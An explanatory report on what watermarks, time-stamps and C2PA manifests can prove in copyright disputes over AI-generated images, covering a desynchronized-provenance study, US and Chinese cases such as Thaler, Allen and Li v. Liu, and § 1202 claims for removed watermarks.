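To settle ownership disputes, Adelsbach and Sadeghi recommend having an independent service date the original and using the watermark only to link the disputed copy to it. On 3 March, before publishing, Ana computes a hash of her original, her marked copy and a record of her mark. She sends only the hash to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and signs the result. Linking services also tie each stamp to earlier ones, which makes it hard even for the service to back-date an entry.

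In July Ana gives the publisher her files and the stamp. The publisher computes the hash again and finds that it matches the stamped one, which shows that these files existed on 3 March. The copy in circulation has a different hash because a website compressed it, but Ana's watermark shows that it derives from her original. Ben's earliest stamp can't be older than 9 March unless he had the picture before she published it. If only one claimant's mark is in the disputed picture, Adelsbach and Sadeghi's rule favours that person. If both marks are, it favours the person with the older stamp, and if neither is, it gives no answer.

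Registration can do the same job if an independent party dates the entries and the owner registers before publication. A C2PA manifest can also include a timestamp from an outside authority. *Watermark-Based Copyright Protection System Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, proposed a "watermark clearance center" that would issue marks and judge disputes. Distributors would tell the center which ranges of watermark values were valid, and the center would treat any mark outside those ranges as an attacker's. According to the article, an attacker's mark could still fall inside a valid range, which would bring back the deadlock, and no such center existed.

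The protocol protects the real author only if she prepared her proof in advance. If Ana had waited to get her stamp until the dispute began on 1 July, and Ben had stamped his copy on 14 May, the rule would have favoured Ben.

Even a correct result shows only that the winner has the older of the two stamps. Ben could still refuse to pay Ana compensation by arguing that she copied the picture from somebody else. Adelsbach and Sadeghi call this the conclusiveness problem. They propose finding every possible author, for example through a registration center, and comparing all their claims. A stamp also proves only that a file existed, not who made it.

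The rule works poorly for independent works that look alike. Adelsbach and Sadeghi's model gives priority to whoever created their work first, because an automatic procedure cannot judge whether the later author worked independently. Such coincidences are more likely with generated images. Gowal and colleagues recommend that the same model, prompt and random seed always produce exactly the same marked output. Two customers of a service could therefore get identical pictures, with identical marks unless the payload named the customer.

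Proving ownership can also make the mark easier to remove. Ana has to show the publisher her mark and her original, and a dishonest publisher could use them to make copies without the mark. Adelsbach and Sadeghi propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic exchange that convinces the publisher that the mark is present without revealing the mark or the original.

### When the metadata contradicts the watermark

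A valid signature and date show who signed a statement and when, but the statement may still be false or incomplete. C2PA doesn't require a signer to disclose that AI made an image, so a valid manifest can omit this. In March 2026, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* tested what happens when an image's signed C2PA manifest and its watermark conflict about its origin.

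The researchers generated 500 images with SDXL and kept one unmarked set as a baseline. They added a Pixel Seal watermark, which they treated as a sign of AI origin, to three copies of the set. The first copy had no manifest, the second had an honest manifest that named SDXL, and the third had a manifest that described only an edit in a photo program. They made three more sets by applying JPEG compression, a slight crop or a simulated screenshot to the third copy, for a total of seven sets and 3,500 images.

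They then uploaded one marked image to the Content Credentials website in three versions. The site did not check for a watermark. It found no credentials when the manifest was missing, identified the image as AI-generated when the manifest was accurate, and presented it as human-edited when the manifest omitted the use of AI. Its only warning in the last two cases was that it didn't recognise the researchers' certificate, which they had signed themselves.

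The proposed joint check reads the manifest and the watermark together and sorts each image into one of five groups. The names are the researchers' own:

| Signed manifest | AI watermark | Group |
|---|---|---|
| None or invalid | Not found | Silent zone |
| None or invalid | Found | Fragile provenance |
| Valid | Not found | Authenticated content |
| Valid, says AI made the image | Found | Verified synthetic |
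| Valid, doesn't mention AI | Found | Authenticated fake |

The check put all 3,500 images in the expected group, including the 2,000 with contradictory signals. None of the alterations brought the mark close to the detection threshold.

The 100% score means that the check sorted the signals correctly, not that it identified every AI image. The 500 unmarked baseline images were also made by AI, and the check correctly put them in the silent zone. The tests included no photographs and no images with a valid manifest but no watermark. If an AI image came from a generator that doesn't mark its output and had a valid manifest that didn't mention AI, the check would call it "authenticated content". The researchers also used only one watermark and controlled both the signing and the detection. They note that if a weaker watermark failed, the misleading manifest would be the only evidence left.

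The label "authenticated fake" also implies bad faith, but a contradiction can be innocent. If a photographer used Apple's Clean Up tool, which adds a SynthID mark, and then signed a manifest that listed only ordinary edits, the joint check would classify the photograph as a fake. It would also misclassify an honestly signed photograph if somebody had added a mark copied from an AI image. A careful verifier would report that the watermark and manifest disagree, then look for other evidence, such as a stored fingerprint, an earlier manifest or a dated original.

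When the researchers wrote their paper, they knew of no service that compared the two signals. OpenAI's checker, released two months later, reads both but gives a positive result if it finds either one. The researchers suggest that C2PA could require editing software to look for existing watermarks before it signs a manifest. The software would then find the contradiction while the person making the statement was still there to explain it. To do this, it would need to read other companies' watermarks, including those with private decoders.

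## What a watermark proves in a copyright dispute over an AI-generated image

Even after ruling out copied and contradictory marks, a verifier can learn at most which service made a picture and which account requested it. Someone who sues over the picture has to show that copyright protects it, that they hold the copyright, and that the defendant copied it instead of independently making a similar one.

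A watermark is most useful for proving copying. Copyright doesn't stop people from making similar pictures independently, which happens easily with image generators. If the service gives every picture its own payload, and the defendant's copy contains the payload of the claimant's picture, it is hard for the defendant to claim that he generated it himself. With a long payload, a chance match is too unlikely to matter, so he would have to argue that somebody had transplanted the mark into his copy. A mark that is the same in all of a service's pictures is much less useful, because a picture he generated there himself would carry it too.

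A watermark can support a claim to own the copyright if its payload leads to a record of the claimant's account. But the claimant may have generated the image for an employer or since sold the rights, and time-stamped registration is better evidence of who had the image first.

A watermark doesn't help show that copyright protects the picture. The encoder writes the same kind of payload whether the user revised the picture a hundred times or typed a one-word prompt. The mark can instead help the defendant, who may cite a positive SynthID result as evidence that the picture has no human author. That argument would be weak against a photographer who had only retouched her picture with an AI tool, but she would have to explain the edit.

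### Thaler v. Perlmutter: a picture with no human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". When he applied to register the picture with the US Copyright Office, he listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Office refused because it registers only works by human authors, and a federal district court agreed.

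On 18 March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) quotes the court's conclusion that the Copyright Act is best read as "making humanity a necessary condition for authorship". The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*. This left the ruling in place but doesn't mean the Supreme Court agreed with it.

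The appeals court's ruling leaves room for copyright in some pictures made with AI. Judge Patricia Millett wrote that the human-authorship rule "does not impede the protection of works made with artificial intelligence", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, since the author can be the person who created, operated or used the system. Thaler had also argued that he was the author because he had created the machine. Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports that the court refused to consider this argument because he had waived it earlier in the case.

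Thaler lost his copyright case even though nobody disputed which machine had made the picture. He had named the machine in his application, so even a perfect watermark would only have confirmed what he had already stated.

### Whether prompts make someone an author

Most people who claim a generated picture say they made it, using AI as a tool. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concluded that prompts alone don't make the user an author, at least with the image generators then generally available. In the Office's view, a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system decides how to express them. People can still have copyright in what they add themselves, such as their own drawing if it remains visible in the output, their edits to a generated picture, or a creative arrangement of several pictures. In an earlier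 decision, the Office registered the text and arrangement of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* but not its AI-generated images.

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in federal court in Colorado, tests this position. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won an art prize at a state fair in 2022. He picked one of the generated images, edited it in Photoshop, enlarged it with other software and applied to register copyright in the final picture as a whole.

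The Office accepted that Allen's edits had added creative work of his own. It offered to register the picture if he disclaimed the part that Midjourney had generated, and refused when he declined. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that he would have received a certificate if he had agreed, and that the Office has registered thousands of works made with AI.

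Allen compares using an image generator to using a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. The Copyright Office argues that he supplied ideas and then chose among the machine's results, and that his effort makes no difference. It cites Midjourney's documentation as evidence that prompts could not control the visual details. The court has to decide whether Allen's many prompts gave him control over the picture or only many chances to get one he liked.

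Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, Allen in August 2025 and the Office in January 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, and the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* lists no event after January 2026. Even a ruling for the Office might not settle whether prompts could ever be enough for copyright. The Office asks the judge to overturn its refusal only if it was arbitrary or lacked factual support, so the judge could find the refusal reasonable on this evidence without deciding that question. The judge would still have to interpret the Copyright Act independently.

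The Office's disclaimer rule requires applicants to identify AI-generated material unless the amount is trivial. A watermark could therefore work against a claimant, because a detector could reveal AI-generated material that the applicant had not identified.

A dispute in California also shows that knowing who made an image may settle little about who owns it. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) describes the fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon figure based on an Indonesian drum. According to court records, a young Indonesian man made it in 15 minutes with seven prompts. Mementum Lab, a French company that represents him, asked the makers of a popular game to pay for using the character. The game's makers sued instead, arguing that nobody owns the character because AI made it.

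Mementum's lawyer replies that even a drawing made in 30 seconds can have copyright. But the company hasn't tried to register a copyright in the United States, and it has countersued for trademark infringement, so the court may never decide whether seven prompts are enough. In a similar case in Genoa, Italy, creators of Italian brainrot characters tried to stop a line of trading cards, and the judge found that their ChatGPT session did not prove that they were the authors (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026, *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright*).

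### Li v. Liu: copyright in a Stable Diffusion picture

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result from the Copyright Office in *Li v. Liu*. The plaintiff, Li, had used Stable Diffusion to make a photograph-like portrait of a young woman at dusk and posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu, tagged as an AI illustration. Four days later, Liu used it to illustrate a poem on another platform.

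Li proved how the picture was made without relying on any watermark. The evidence included the original image file and a video that repeated the process, showing the models Li had downloaded, the prompts and the settings. In the video, Li generated a first picture, then reduced the influence of an add-on model, changed the random seed by one and added words such as "shy" and "cool pose" to the prompt. The fourth picture was the disputed one. Li also changed individual prompts and settings in front of the court, which changed the results. The court found no evidence against Li's account and accepted it.

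The judges acknowledged that the model had drawn nearly all of the lines and colours, but held that Li had designed the figure through the prompts and the composition through the settings, and that refining the result reflected personal taste and judgement. Li had copied most of the list of unwanted features from an online forum, but this did not change the outcome. The court said that each case depends on its facts, and more specific and unusual instructions are more likely to show personal expression.

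The court also compared using the model to hiring a painter. A commissioned painter normally counts as the author because the painter makes independent choices. The judges said that current AI models have no will of their own, so the person using one is the creator. They also ruled out the model's designer, who had produced the tool but had no part in making this picture.

Li used far fewer prompts than Allen, so effort doesn't explain why the Beijing court and the Copyright Office reached different results. Both accept that the machine did most of the drawing, but the court looked for the user's choices in the finished picture, while the Office looks for control over how the picture expresses the user's ideas.

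The watermark in *Li v. Liu* was visible. When someone downloads a picture from Xiaohongshu, the platform adds its name and the poster's user number to the image. Li submitted a video of a download to show this. Liu's copy had no such marks, and Liu could not say where it came from or recall whether anyone had removed a watermark, so the court presumed that Liu had removed the watermark.

The platform had assigned the number and added the watermark, but the number corresponded to Li, who told the court that it served as a signature. The judges therefore treated it as a way of naming the author and held that removing it infringed Li's right to be credited. For this and for the unauthorised publication of the picture, they ordered Liu to post an apology for at least 24 hours and to pay 500 yuan (about $70), a tenth of what Li had asked for.

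The Beijing court had no reason to consider invisible watermarks, but an invisible payload would fit part of this reasoning, because a service assigns and embeds it and it can correspond to one customer. Readers can see from a signature who made a picture, but they can learn this from an invisible payload only if they use a decoder and can look up the result. It would also be harder to presume that the defendant had removed an invisible mark, because it can disappear by accident.

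### Later Chinese courts asked for records

Other Chinese courts have since recognised copyright in AI-generated pictures. A court in Changshu did so for a picture showing half a heart, using reasoning similar to that in *Li v. Liu* (Technology's Legal Edge, *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright*, 2025).

In March 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, China, refused copyright protection for AI-generated pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, and an appeal failed. The plaintiff had generated the pictures again for the case, but the new ones differed significantly from the originals, and the plaintiff admitted that the output was partly random. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), the court said that claimants must document how they made a picture and show distinctive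 choices, such as refined prompts or adjusted settings, that changed the AI's first output.

The Beijing Internet Court took a similar line in a case it announced in September 2025. A content creator named Zhou had sued a technology company over a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. Schwegman's *Beijing Internet Court requires evidence of creative effort to claim copyright protection* reports that claimants must explain, and submit evidence of, their creative thinking, their prompts, and how they selected and changed the results. According to Linklaters' *China*, Zhou had kept no original records of the process and offered only re-creations made during the lawsuit. Zhou lost, and a higher court upheld the decision.

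Re-creation worked for Li because Li could produce the disputed picture itself, using a downloaded model and a known seed. Customers of an online service may not be able to, since the service may hide the seed or replace the model, so they need to save their prompts and drafts as they work.

A watermark could help such a customer find the missing records. If its payload leads to the service's log of the original request, and the log includes the prompt and date, the customer has a record made before the dispute began. The watermark would also tie that log entry to this picture. But the service would have to still have the log and agree to release it, and a record of one request wouldn't show why the customer chose this picture over the others.

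The company that Zhou sued also argued that the two sides had worked together on the prompts. An account number could not settle that kind of dispute, because two people can write prompts from the same account.

Chinese courts don't necessarily protect the prompts used to generate an image. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) describes a plaintiff who had written six sets of Midjourney prompts, asking for jellyfish, mushrooms and other subjects in the style of the artist Alphonse Mucha. The court held that copyright did not protect the prompts. A watermark check also wouldn't show that someone had reused another person's prompts, because doing so generates a new picture with a new payload.

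### Removing a watermark under US law

An American claimant might also sue someone for removing the watermark. Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 1202) protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms for using it. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation.

The definition also includes links to such information and "identifying numbers or symbols" that refer to it. A payload that leads to a register entry naming the picture's author seems to fit. The section covers information in digital form, and its wording does not require that information to be visible. TrustMark's identifier, which can lead to a signed record of the creator, would therefore be a strong candidate.

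Other payloads fit the definition of copyright management information less well. A mark that means only "made with Google AI" identifies a tool, not an author, owner or title. The definition also excludes personal information that identifies a user of a work, which could rule out the payloads a picture agency uses to trace which customer leaked a copy. A defendant might argue that the exclusion also covers an AI service's customer account number, but the customer could reply that the number identifies the author. The defendant could also argue that the public learns nothing from a number that only the service can look up.

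No court appears to have decided whether an invisible payload in an image counts as copyright management information.

The claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally removed or altered the information, or distributed copies knowing that someone had removed it without permission. The claimant must also prove that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would encourage, enable, make easier or hide an infringement.

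It is hard to prove that someone removed an invisible watermark intentionally and knew that doing so would lead to infringement. A social network that shrinks every upload isn't trying to remove a particular watermark, and a person who crops a picture may not know it contains one. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued over software that had stripped the metadata from their property photographs. They lost in a federal appeals court because they could not show that the company knew, or had reason to know, that this would lead to infringement. A claimant would have a better case against someone who used a watermark-removal tool and then sold the picture.

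Section 1202 also forbids knowingly supplying false information to enable or hide an infringement. This could apply to someone who overwrites a creator's TrustMark identifier with their own. The claimant would still have to prove that purpose, and the original identifier would no longer be there as evidence.

Recent rulings on this section in AI cases have concerned the material used to train models. According to Sookman, a New York judge ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that a claim against OpenAI for intentionally removing copyright management information was strong enough to proceed. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

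A claim for removing a watermark depends on an infringement, or at least on the defendant having had reason to expect one. If a picture has no copyright, nobody can infringe it, so removing its watermark cannot enable or hide an infringement. The picture also has no copyright owner whose permission the defendant needed.

A 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training AI on books, used similar logic. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the plaintiffs' claim that Meta had removed copyright management information because he had already found Meta's copying to be fair use on the evidence in that case, so the removal could not have hidden an infringement. Perkins Coie's *Court Sides With Meta on Fair Use and DMCA Questions* describes both rulings. A court that followed this reasoning would probably reject a similar claim over a picture made with prompts alone. The claimant would have a better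 chance if the picture included protected human work, such as Allen's edits in Photoshop, and the defendant had copied that part.

### Rights under a provider's terms

A generator's terms can settle who holds any rights as between the provider and the user, but they can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. The Stable Diffusion licence that Li submitted, CreativeML Open RAIL++-M, states that the licensor "claims no rights in the Output You generate using the Model" and makes the user responsible for the output. The Beijing court cited this clause as a further reason why the model's designer had no claim to Li's picture. A provider that transfers its rights to the customer can transfer only the rights it has, which may be none. The terms also bind only people who accepted them, so a stranger who copies the picture from a website hasn't broken them. A watermark may show which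 provider's terms applied when someone made the picture and which account had accepted them.

### The same lighthouse picture in two countries

Suppose Ana makes the lighthouse picture on an online service. She writes 40 prompts, adjusts the settings, picks one of the results and doesn't edit it by hand. The service gives the picture its own 256-bit payload and records her account, her prompts and the date. After she publishes the picture, Ben copies it from her website and sells it on calendars.

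Ana finds a calendar image online and asks the service to check it. The decoder reads 250 of the 256 bits correctly, and the register links the payload to a request from her account on 2 March 2026. A court in the United States or China would probably conclude from this that Ben's picture is a copy of Ana's. The table shows the likely result on each point if she sued in either country.

| What Ana has to show | What the match contributes | United States | China |
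|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright protects the picture | Nothing directly, but it leads to the log of her prompts | Probably not | Probably, if her records show her creative choices |
| She holds the copyright | Her account ordered the picture | There is probably no copyright to hold | Probably |
| Ben copied the picture | Strong evidence | Proved, but it doesn't help her | Proved |

In the United States, Ana would probably lose. American authors generally have to apply for registration before they can sue for infringement, and the Copyright Office would probably refuse her application because, under its current position, her prompts would not make her the author. A court could disagree with the Office, and a ruling for Allen would improve her chances. If Ben had also erased the watermark, a claim under section 1202 would probably fail too, because he would not have been hiding an infringement.

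She would have a stronger case if she had painted the sky herself over the generated one. She could then register her own contribution and disclaim the rest, and the watermark would help to prove that Ben had copied the image, including her sky. If Ben had used only the generated lighthouse and sea, she would probably still lose.

In China, Ana would have a good chance of winning with the service's log, her saved drafts and an explanation of her choices. Chinese courts have disagreed about generated pictures and are not bound by *Li v. Liu*, so the result would be uncertain. She could ask for an apology and damages, but the damages might be small, since Li received only 500 yuan.

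If the service had deleted its log and Ana had saved only the final picture, she would probably lose in China as well. The register might still link the payload to her account, and Ben's copy would still match. But like Zhou, she would have no record of the choices that could make her the author.
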